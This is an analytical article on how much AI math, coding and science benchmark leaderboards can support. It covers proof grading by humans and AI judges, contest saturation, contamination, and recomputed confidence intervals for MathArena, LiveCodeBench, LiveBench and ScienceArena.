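The percentages fit four attempts at each problem, or 168 points. GPT-5.5 lost 3 of those points and GPT-5.4 lost 8. This five-point gap can't be evidence that GPT-5.5 would do better on new problems, because marks are whole numbers and a model must lead by at least six points to be ahead on all six problems. GPT-5.5 also came out in April 2026, a month after the contest.

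GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 40 points out of 168, or about 24 percentage points. On these six problems, that lead is statistically significant, because even if Gemini's marks had varied between attempts as much as its average allows, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini is also significant, but only narrowly.

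GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini would be statistically significant for new problems only if GPT-5.5 scored higher on all six contest problems. This is unlikely because Gemini, given its score, probably solved at least one of the easier problems on every attempt. The same condition applies to the 48-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Evidence that those two models differ on other problems has to come partly from other tests, though it would be unreasonable to conclude that they are equally good at proofs.

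The order is even less certain lower in the ranking. Kimi K2.6 finished 4.2 percentage points ahead of Opus 4.6, a difference of 7 points out of 168, or one full solution. On MathArena's final-answer problems, Opus led by 78.3% to 72.5%, so Kimi may be relatively better at writing proofs, but a difference of one solution in 24 attempts is too small to tell.

### How wrong an AI judge can be

Human graders make random errors. If one grader's mark is typically a point off on each proof, the total for a six-problem paper is typically √6, or 2.4, points off. Averaging over four attempts, each marked by two independent graders, reduces this to 0.9 points, the same as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in 2025. Averaging doesn't remove the error if both graders misjudge the same argument in every attempt.

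For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues tried to save human effort by using AI judges first. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. Some schemes gave no credit for small variations on a valid approach, so the researchers rewrote large parts of them. Gemini also put all the proofs into a standard format without changing the mathematics.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked every proof independently, and they could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest counted, because AI judges tend to mark too generously. If not, each judge received the others' assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. Finally, the researchers reviewed every solution by hand.

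They published the results for three of the models:

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury of three | GPT-5.4 alone | Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini gave Opus 4.6 a score 19 percentage points too high. That is 8 points out of 42, more than one problem is worth. More attempts would not remove this error, because Gemini would also score those proofs too high.

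Generous marking also shrinks the gaps between models. Weaker models gain most because more of their proofs contain mistakes that a judge can overlook. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 was 48 points after human review but only 29 when Gemini graded the proofs. The order of the three models stayed the same under every judge, but it might have changed if their scores had been closer.

AI judges may favour their own work. Gemini restored 44% of the points that human graders had deducted from its own proofs and 36% of those deducted from Opus's. Opus restored 23% of the points deducted from Gemini's proofs and 22% of those deducted from its own. Most of the error is therefore general leniency, and three models on six problems are too few to establish a small additional bias towards a judge's own proofs.

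The comparison with human marks somewhat overstates the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and the jury, which appear almost perfect. The human reviewers could read the AI judges' explanations while they worked, so their marks were not independent of the judges'. On the two geometry problems, many proofs ran to pages of algebra, and the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every mistake. Any error that all three missed would therefore go unpenalized in the human scores too.

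### Official juries

MathArena also persuaded the organisers of two university contests in 2025 to have their own juries mark AI solutions. The Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest with ten problems, accepted one submission. Its graders did not know that an AI had written it, and the format did not reveal this because human contestants also hand in PDF files. The Putnam accepted six submissions, and its graders knew that AI had written them but not which model had written each one.

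The Schweitzer arrangement protects better against prejudice for or against AI. But a single submission can't show how much a model's score varies between attempts, or how one model compares with another. Six Putnam submissions allow some comparison. The Putnam graders marked them only in the second round, when they re-mark the best human papers, but they used the same marking schemes for the AI and human papers.

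The highest Putnam score that Dekoninck and colleagues report is 86%, or about 103 points out of 120, for DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale running inside a program called DeepSeekMath-V2. They say this would have placed it among the top three human contestants. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, the best of the 4,329 students scored 110. The seven-point gap is less than one problem is worth, so the system could easily have beaten the best student on a different exam. The system was also the best of several entries, so its score is subject to the winner's curse.

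Another entrant, the company Axiom, avoided human graders by having its AxiomProver system write its 2025 Putnam proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. An official proctor supplied the problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system proved all twelve, eight of them within the exam time. Computer checking eliminates errors by human judges, but it also rules out partial credit, since Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

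AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems within the students' time limit and all twelve with more time. Both results are correct, and the difference between them is larger than most gaps between systems on a leaderboard.

### The IMO in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 points at the 2025 IMO, but different people marked their proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score in a statement quoted by The Independent and said that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI had not officially entered. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the company recruited three former IMO medallists to grade each proof blind, and all three had to agree. Blind grading usually means that graders don't see each other's marks or know where a proof came from.

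The conditions of the AI attempts were more controversial than the marking. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects that asking a few of the contest's graders to check a solution is very different from official grading, and argues that someone outside the AI companies should set and publish the rules. Dolinar's confirmation answers the objection about DeepMind's marks but not the one about the rules. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing power they used.

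Publicly available models did much worse that summer. In *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025), Bieganowski, Strzelecki and colleagues note that no model in MathArena's tests scored above 38.1% at the 2025 IMO, although models scored over 90% at the IMC, a contest for university students. They attribute the gap to the greater originality that IMO problems require. The choice of systems probably also contributed, because the IMC test included a version of DeepMind's gold-medal system, which the 38.1% figure evidently excludes.

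In 2026, as Chen reported, the Chinese company RedNote announced a perfect score of 42. Huawei, another Chinese company, announced the same score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said that companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit without human help, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other AI models and reported that each scored 42.

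### What one gold medal establishes

An officially graded gold medal shows that expert graders accepted a system's proofs of most or all of that year's problems. If the problems were new, the system did not copy the proofs from published solutions. No confidence interval is needed to establish this achievement.

The medal does not show how often the system would succeed again. Many systems write several proofs and submit the one they judge best. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of proving each problem in one attempt and can always recognise a correct proof. With one attempt per problem, it would average about 8 points out of 42. With 32 attempts per problem, it would solve any given problem with probability 1 − 0.8³², or 99.9%, and would almost always score 42.

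Real systems work roughly like this. On harder problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 generates and checks many candidate proofs in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Deepseekmath v2 is Deepseeks latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. RedNote's 2026 entry used an internal program that repeatedly generated, checked and improved proofs, according to DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). The model and that program achieved the entry's perfect score together, so someone running the model alone should not expect to match it.

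Selecting among proofs is a legitimate way to solve problems, and recognising a correct proof is a valuable skill. But a score from one attempt and a score from the best of 32 measure different things, and the second can cost 32 or more times as much to produce. A company that reports a medal should say how many proofs the system generated for each one it submitted.

Companies can also choose which results to announce. OpenAI decided to evaluate its model on the 2025 IMO only after seeing promising results in testing. A company whose system scores 20 points has little reason to publish that score, so the announced scores are probably higher on average than the scores of all the systems that tried.

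A medal can also depend on a very small margin. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, at a cost of 12 cents. This shows that a cheap model can reach that score, but not that it usually wins gold, because it attempted each problem only once and two fewer points would have meant silver.

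### Tracking progress without ranking models

Dekoninck and colleagues say that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and can only track the field's overall progress. The summary of their conference paper still highlights GPT-5.5's 98% on the 2026 USAMO as evidence that leading models can solve extremely hard problems. These positions are compatible because a claim about how far models have come doesn't depend on which model ranks first.

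The rise in USAMO scores is large enough to detect with only six problems a year. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 95%. That is roughly none of the six problems solved in 2025 and all six in 2026. If all twelve problems were equally likely to be solved, the chance that the six solved problems would all come from the same year would be 2 in 924, or about 0.2%.

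An easier exam doesn't explain the rise in scores well either. Opus 4.6 and Step 3.5 Flash both lost more than half the points in 2026, so the problems were still hard for some capable models. Epoch AI found a similar rise when it placed problems from the AIME, the USAMO and the IMO on one difficulty scale. By the time of GPT-5, public models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5 on that scale, and GPT-5 solved more than two thirds of those rated 6 to 7.

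The best announced IMO scores are weaker evidence of yearly progress. They rose from four problems solved in 2024 to 35 points in 2025 and 42 in 2026, a gain of about one problem each year. Either gain could have occurred because that year's hardest problem was slightly easier. The conditions also changed. In 2024, Google's system took two to three days on problems that students had nine hours to solve.

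## What the published leaderboards can support

Five public leaderboards rank models on recent problems, and their designers have made different compromises to keep the problems new. MathArena has moved from contests to questions drawn from new research papers. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder collection from Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics. LiveBench mixes contest problems with tasks such as language puzzles and following detailed instructions. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on olympiads in physics, chemistry and biology.

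| Leaderboard | Problems and attempts | New problems | Intervals | Leading models | What the results resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 157 final-answer questions, 163 false claims, 53 formal proofs; mostly one or two attempts | monthly, formal proofs quarterly | simulation for the overall score, normal formula for each edition | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead of Opus 5.5, but not clearly ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
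| LiveCodeBench | set by the chosen date window | dated by contest | depend on the window | no single ranking | with 120 problems and one attempt, no lead under 5 points |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 collected; scores fit 71 easy and 71 medium problems, one attempt | daily | none beside the ratings | o4-mini-high (June 2025) | its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on medium problems |
| LiveBench | 318 tasks in three categories | periodic releases | Xu and colleagues' resampling of tasks | one model alone in the top group (April 2025) | one leader overall, 19 models level on instruction following |
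| ScienceArena | 13 contests, one answer to each part | yearly contests | for four 2026 contests, clustered by question sequence | Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, GPT-5.5 on those four contests | strong models from weak ones, but not first place from second |

The LiveCodeBench Pro and LiveBench results are from spring 2025 and are for models that are now obsolete. The problems from that time are also no longer fresh for current Claude models.

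### How saturation ended MathArena's contest rankings

A contest is saturated when the leading models solve nearly every problem, so their scores no longer separate them. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, or about one missed problem on each. The higher scores in MathArena's September 2026 listing exceed these by one problem or less.

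With one attempt per problem, a lead must be at least six problems to be significant. A model that solves 29 of 30 can therefore be significantly ahead only of models that solve 23 (77%) or fewer. No model can be significantly ahead of it, because even a perfect score would be only one problem higher.

Saturated contests can also hide mistakes in how an evaluator runs a model. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.6, they matched its nearly perfect published score on the 2026 AIME, which suggested that their settings were right. On a harder set of problems, the model kept running out of space for its answer because a setting was off. Anthropic's software warned against using that setting because it was out of date, but turning it on raised the score significantly.

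They have retired all their contest benchmarks, citing saturation and contamination. The AIME and HMMT remain useful for testing smaller models and new training methods, whose scores are low enough to show differences.

### Apex and the problems that four models failed

Before they stopped using contests, the MathArena researchers tried to keep only the hardest problems. They searched the 2025 competitions for candidates and turned some proof problems into questions with a final answer. In August 2025 they ran Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four times on each candidate. A problem entered the Apex set only if all sixteen answers were wrong. Twelve problems qualified, and another 48 with at least one failed attempt went into a set called Apex Shortlist.

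This rule gives the four chosen models a score of zero on Apex, so their scores can't be compared with those of models tested later. Suppose GPT-5 and a fifth model can each solve 20% of the candidate problems. If the fifth model's successes are independent of the other four models' failures, it will score about 20% on Apex, while GPT-5 will score zero. The real bias is smaller, because the same problems tend to be hard for every model, but it still favours any model that wasn't used in the selection.

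Some of the zeros are also due to chance. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails all four attempts 66% of the time. GPT-5 would probably solve a few of the Apex problems if it were run on them again.

The selection rule also explains why half of the 24 late-stage candidates proved defective. A model can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake, so a faulty problem almost always passes a test that requires every model to fail. Suppose 12 of 400 candidates are faulty, and all four models fail on only 3% of the sound ones. About 12 faulty problems and 12 sound ones then pass the test. If nobody had removed the faulty problems, even a perfect model would have scored about 50%.

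The best models later reached 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. The Apex score shows clear progress, since the four original models solved none of its twelve problems in a total of 192 attempts. It is much less useful for ranking the new models, because 80% on twelve problems has a margin of error of roughly ±23 points.

### Monthly questions from research papers

MathArena now has three active benchmarks. In ArXivMath, models must give a final answer. In BrokenArXiv, they are asked to prove a false claim. In ArXivLean, they must write a proof that a computer can check. ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv get new questions every month, and ArXivLean gets them every quarter. Each monthly edition counts towards the ranking for three months.

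Since August 2026, the researchers have looked especially for papers that settle an open question. For ArXivMath, GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then reads each remaining paper in full and writes one question with its answer. Next, it checks that the paper supports the answer and that the question includes all necessary definitions and gives no hints. A person reviews the remaining questions. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work. Even so, the researchers skipped the July 2026 edition because they lacked the money to create and run it.

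For most of the year, these questions are newer than those from any yearly contest, and they are harder. Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that resolved an open problem. However, there are no student scores for comparison, and the difficulty depends on how a model and a few reviewers pick the questions.

An OpenAI model writes the questions and OpenAI models lead the ranking, so the questions may favour them. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this bias by having GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each write 65 questions from the same month's papers. Four models answered all three sets, and they ranked in the same order on each, with GPT-6.1 Sol first. Gemini did worst on the questions it had written. These results make a large bias towards the question writer unlikely, but nobody reviewed the questions by hand, and 65 questions are too few to rule out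 an advantage of a few points.

### Recomputing two intervals

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October edition of ArXivMath, with a published 95% interval of 84.5% to 96.4%. These figures are consistent with 85 correct answers out of 94, from two attempts at each of 47 questions. The interval was calculated as if the 94 answers were independent, which is the same fault as in MathArena's 2025 results.

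The right interval for new questions depends on how the nine wrong answers were spread across the questions. If the model failed nine different questions once each, the margin is ± 5.7 points, slightly less than the published ± 5.9. If it failed four questions twice and one question once, the margin is ± 8.2. The most cautious calculation assumes the second attempt at each question adds no information. Using the Wilson formula with 47 trials, it gives a range of 79% to 96%, so the published lower end could be more than five points too high.

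The error goes the other way on BrokenArXiv. An answer earns three points for stating that the claim is false, two for admitting to having no complete proof, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the false statement. On the September edition, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the claim in 55 of 106 answers, admitted to having no complete proof in 49 and claimed a proof in 2, for a score of 82.7%.

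The published margin of ± 7.2 points comes from a formula for answers marked either 0 or 100%. Nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers earned either 67% or 100%, so its marks varied much less. Calculated from the actual marks, the margin is ± 3.8 points if all 106 answers are independent, and ± 5.4 points if the two attempts at each of the 53 claims always earned the same mark.

BrokenArXiv scores also look higher than many readers would expect, because the marking scheme gives 66.7% to a model that always declines to answer. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, between 40% and 54%, on the three active editions.

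### GPT-6.1 Sol against Opus 5.5

On the August edition of ArXivMath, with one attempt per question, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 55 of 57 correctly and Opus 5.5 answered 49. The result of a paired test depends on whether Opus also missed the two questions that Sol missed:

| Questions that both models missed | Sol ahead | Opus ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
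| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

A lead of almost 11 points is therefore significant only if both of Sol's misses were also Opus's.

Combining the three editions gives a firmer answer. Over all 157 active questions, Sol's average was 10.2 points higher than Opus's. The uncertainty would be largest if the two models never failed the same question, and even then the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2.7 to 17.7 points. So Sol is better than Opus at questions of this kind, although someone who picked this pair after seeing the whole leaderboard would need stronger evidence.

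Opus's lead over Sol on ArXivLean is consistent with Opus proving 25 of the 53 problems and Sol proving 19, which is also a gap of six. The lead is statistically significant only if Opus proved every problem that Sol proved.

Anyone can replace these bounds with exact results by using the individual model answers in AIMS's *MathArena Platform*, a data collection hosted at Stanford. It covers 68 models and 1,414 questions from the three research benchmarks and the 2026 USAMO.

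### What MathArena's rank ranges leave out

MathArena's overall score averages a model's results over all 373 active questions, with predictions from item response theory for any that it hasn't attempted. These were the top four models in October 2026:

| Model | Overall score | 95% interval | 95% rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.6% | 78.2 to 83.0 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% | 73.4 to 82.2 | 1 to 2 |
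| GPT-6 Sol | 75.6% | 71.7 to 79.4 | 2 to 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | 72.7 to 78.0 | 3 to 7 |

The data do not show which of the first two models is better, but they do show that Opus 5.5 ranks below GPT-6.1 Sol, since their rank ranges do not overlap.

The researchers get these ranges from a thousand simulated evaluations. Each simulation draws a new random result for every question that each AI model attempted, using the success probabilities from the fitted statistical model. It then refits the statistical model and recalculates all the scores and ranks. The spread of the results shows how much the leaderboard might change if the researchers repeated the same evaluations.

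The simulation never draws new questions, but this matters little for GPT-6.1 Sol. The variation in its actual marks implies a margin of at most about ± 2.8 points for a new set of 373 questions with the same mix of the three benchmarks, compared with ± 2.4 in the table. With so many questions and only one or two attempts at most of them, the simulated variation is nearly as large as the variation from drawing new questions.

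The choice of benchmarks matters more. The average gives every question the same weight, so ArXivLean, where Opus leads, counts for only 14% of the total. If the three benchmarks counted equally, GPT-6.1 Sol would score 70.6% and Opus 69.1%, and the gap would shrink from 5.3 points to 1.5. The data do not determine which weights are right. Dekoninck and colleagues tested something similar by leaving out one family of benchmarks at a time. Seven of the top ten models stayed in the top ten throughout, but one of those seven moved by six places, which is more than any of the ranges in the table allow for.

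The simulation also draws its results from the same statistical model that it then fits, so it can't reveal errors in that model. The statistical model assumes that each AI model has a single level of ability, and the results on formal proofs already cast doubt on that. The simulation can't reveal mistakes in running the AI models either, because it is based on the scores from those runs. When the researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt made it stop reasoning too early, and its score rose significantly after they removed the phrase.

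Large differences between models are still clear despite these limits. GPT-6.1 Sol is 26 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in these results. The researchers estimate that o4-mini, the leader in May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current questions.

### LiveCodeBench's date window

LiveCodeBench lets visitors choose a range of dates and see the models' scores on problems published in that range. To test a model on fresh problems, a visitor starts the range after the model's training cutoff. For a fair comparison of two models, the range has to start after the later of the two cutoffs, so a new model shortens the usable range for every comparison that includes it.

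If the collection grows by 40 problems a month and a model solves 80% of them with one attempt each, its score for the past year has a 95% margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points. The margin is ±7.2 points for the past three months and ±12.4 points for the past month. The score for the newest month is therefore the least precise, although it is also the safest from contamination. The mix of easy and hard problems can also change from month to month, so two models' scores from different windows are not comparable.

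An adjustable window also lets a developer choose the dates that make its model look best. If a model is equally good in four separate three-month windows, the best of its four scores will be about 4 points too high on average. This is the winner's curse applied to dates instead of models. A developer can avoid this bias by fixing the window before running the test, and readers have reason to doubt a score when the window's start and end dates have no obvious explanation.

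Zheng and colleagues also say that LiveCodeBench runs programs in inconsistent environments and that some of its test cases are too weak to catch wrong programs. Weak tests raise the scores of poor models most, because those models write more wrong programs. If the tests miss one wrong program in ten, a model with a true solve rate of 90% scores 91%, and a model with a true solve rate of 50% scores 55%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36.

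### Ratings from programming contests

LiveCodeBench Pro leaves out LeetCode problems, which Zheng and colleagues consider easier and more likely to be in training data. They collected each problem while the contest was running, before solutions appeared online. This guards against contamination for models released before the contest. But o4-mini, which led the ranking, came out after they had assembled the collection, so its training data could have included the problems. The same doubt applies to the leaders of MathArena's 2025 tables.

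The main ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every contestant and every problem has a number. Under the usual formula, the chance that a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 9% when the problem is rated 400 points higher. These were the top three models in June 2025:

| Model | Easy (up to 2,000) | Medium (2,000 to 3,000) | Hard (over 3,000) | Rating |
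|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |

All the percentages for easy and medium problems are consistent with 71 problems in each group, so the scores rest on far fewer problems than the 584 in the collection. On the medium problems, o4-mini-high solved 38 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18. This difference is statistically significant however many problems both models solved, because the p-value is about 0.01 even if they solved none in common. On the easy problems, o4-mini-high solved 59 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50, and the p-value could range from 0.004 to 0.16 depending on how many problems both solved.

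Zheng and colleagues emphasise that no model solved any of the hard problems. At the time this was fair evidence that the models were below the best human programmers, but it adds little information beyond the ratings. A contestant rated 2,116 has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and a smaller chance on anything harder, so a score of zero is expected at that rating.

A model's rating is most precise when the problems are near its own level. With thirty such problems, the 95% margin of error is about ±124 points, which equals o4-mini-high's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A problem rated 400 points higher or lower provides only a third as much information. A long contest can therefore measure a model poorly if many of its problems are very easy or very hard.

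Ratings also depend on which contests and opponents go into them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68 easy and medium problems and o3-mini solved 67, but their ratings are 215 points apart. The formula above would give them nearly equal ratings on these problems, because only the number solved affects the estimate when contestants face the same problems. The gap probably comes from other parts of the rating calculation, which compares each model with the people who took part in the contests.

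*CodeElo* (2025) avoids weak test cases by submitting the models' programs to Codeforces itself, which checks them with its own hidden tests. Its ratings come from six months of contests, and o1-mini's was the highest, at 1,578. That figure isn't directly comparable with a rating from LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses different contests and a different calculation. Ratings also depend on the conditions of the test. Zheng and colleagues cite reports that o4-mini-high reaches more than 2,700 when it can use a terminal and a search engine. Someone rated 2,700 is expected to solve 76% of problems rated 2,500, compared with 10% for someone rated 2,116.

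### LiveBench and the effect of mixing tasks

LiveBench includes more questions by using sources other than contests. This makes the overall score more precise but harder to interpret, since strong results on language puzzles can offset weak results in programming.

Xu and colleagues applied their correction for the winner's curse to LiveBench data from April 2025, which cover 81 models and three categories but not mathematics. They also sorted the models into groups whose rank intervals share at least one position. The last two columns give the size of the leading group when the intervals contain 80% or 99% of each model's simulated ranks:

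| Tasks | Number | Top score | Corrected | Leading group, 80% | Leading group, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 | 6 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 | 9 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 | 42 |

Under the looser standard, a single model leads the combined score. On programming alone, two models share the lead, or nine with the stricter intervals. The 50 instruction-following tasks hardly rank the best models, and an AIME has even fewer problems.

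Precision also depends on how the categories are combined. Xu and colleagues gave every task the same weight, so instruction following makes up 16% of their combined score. If each category counted for a third, the 50 instruction-following results, which are the noisiest, would have about twice the influence. Assuming all tasks are equally variable, the standard error would rise by about 11%, the same increase as cutting the benchmark from 318 tasks to 257. The full LiveBench ranking includes more categories, so the one model that leads in these data may not lead the full ranking.

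### ScienceArena's thirteen olympiads

Zhao and colleagues collected thirteen science contests and tested fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026. Most questions have several linked parts and give marks for partial progress. Olympiad medallists checked the problems, and an AI judge marked the answers. On two 2025 contests, the judge's totals for five older models, out of 30 or 60, were all within one point of the medallists' totals.

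Only two of the thirteen contests, the international physics and chemistry olympiads of July 2026, came out after all fourteen models. Zhao and colleagues decline to call even these clean, because they could not establish which version of each model they had accessed or when its training ended. A new contest can also be saturated as soon as it is released. On the physics olympiad, six of the fourteen models scored 29.75 out of 30.

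Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average over all thirteen contests, 88.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is second with 86.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on eight contests, lower on four and the same on one. A sign test that treats each contest as one observation gives a p-value of 0.39. More than half of the lead in the average comes from a single contest, the 2025 European physics olympiad. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the lowest-ranked model, MiniMax M2.7, on all thirteen contests, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.0002.

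GPT-5.5 is only fifth overall but comes first on four of the 2026 contests combined, with 93.3% against 89.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Again one contest, the Nordic–Baltic physics olympiad, accounts for about nine tenths of the lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on all nine other contests, but lost to it on three of these four and tied on the other. Chance is a poor explanation for this split. The four contests are mostly newer than the nine, but Zhao and colleagues also ran them differently, giving GPT-5.5 and Gemini the original pictures instead of text alone and using a stricter marking procedure. We can't tell from the results which of these differences helped GPT-5.5.

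How the questions are presented can also change the ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared giving a model a whole problem at once with giving it one part at a time. On the Chinese physics olympiad, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 286 points to 242 with whole problems, but Gemini led by 302 to 290 with separate parts. Gemini's gain of 19 percentage points is far larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

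The judge for the four 2026 contests was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also one of the contestants. Favouritism probably doesn't explain why Gemini models do well overall, because they took the top three places in the biology olympiad, where a program checks answers against a fixed key. It could still affect close results elsewhere.

Medals are no more reliable than ranks. Expert graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released before the contests, 36.71 points on the 2025 chemistry olympiad, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 36.6. When Zhao and colleagues ran three newer models repeatedly on the 2026 chemistry olympiad, each model's total score had a standard deviation of between 0.8 and 2.6 points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro varies by a similar amount, another run could easily have earned silver.
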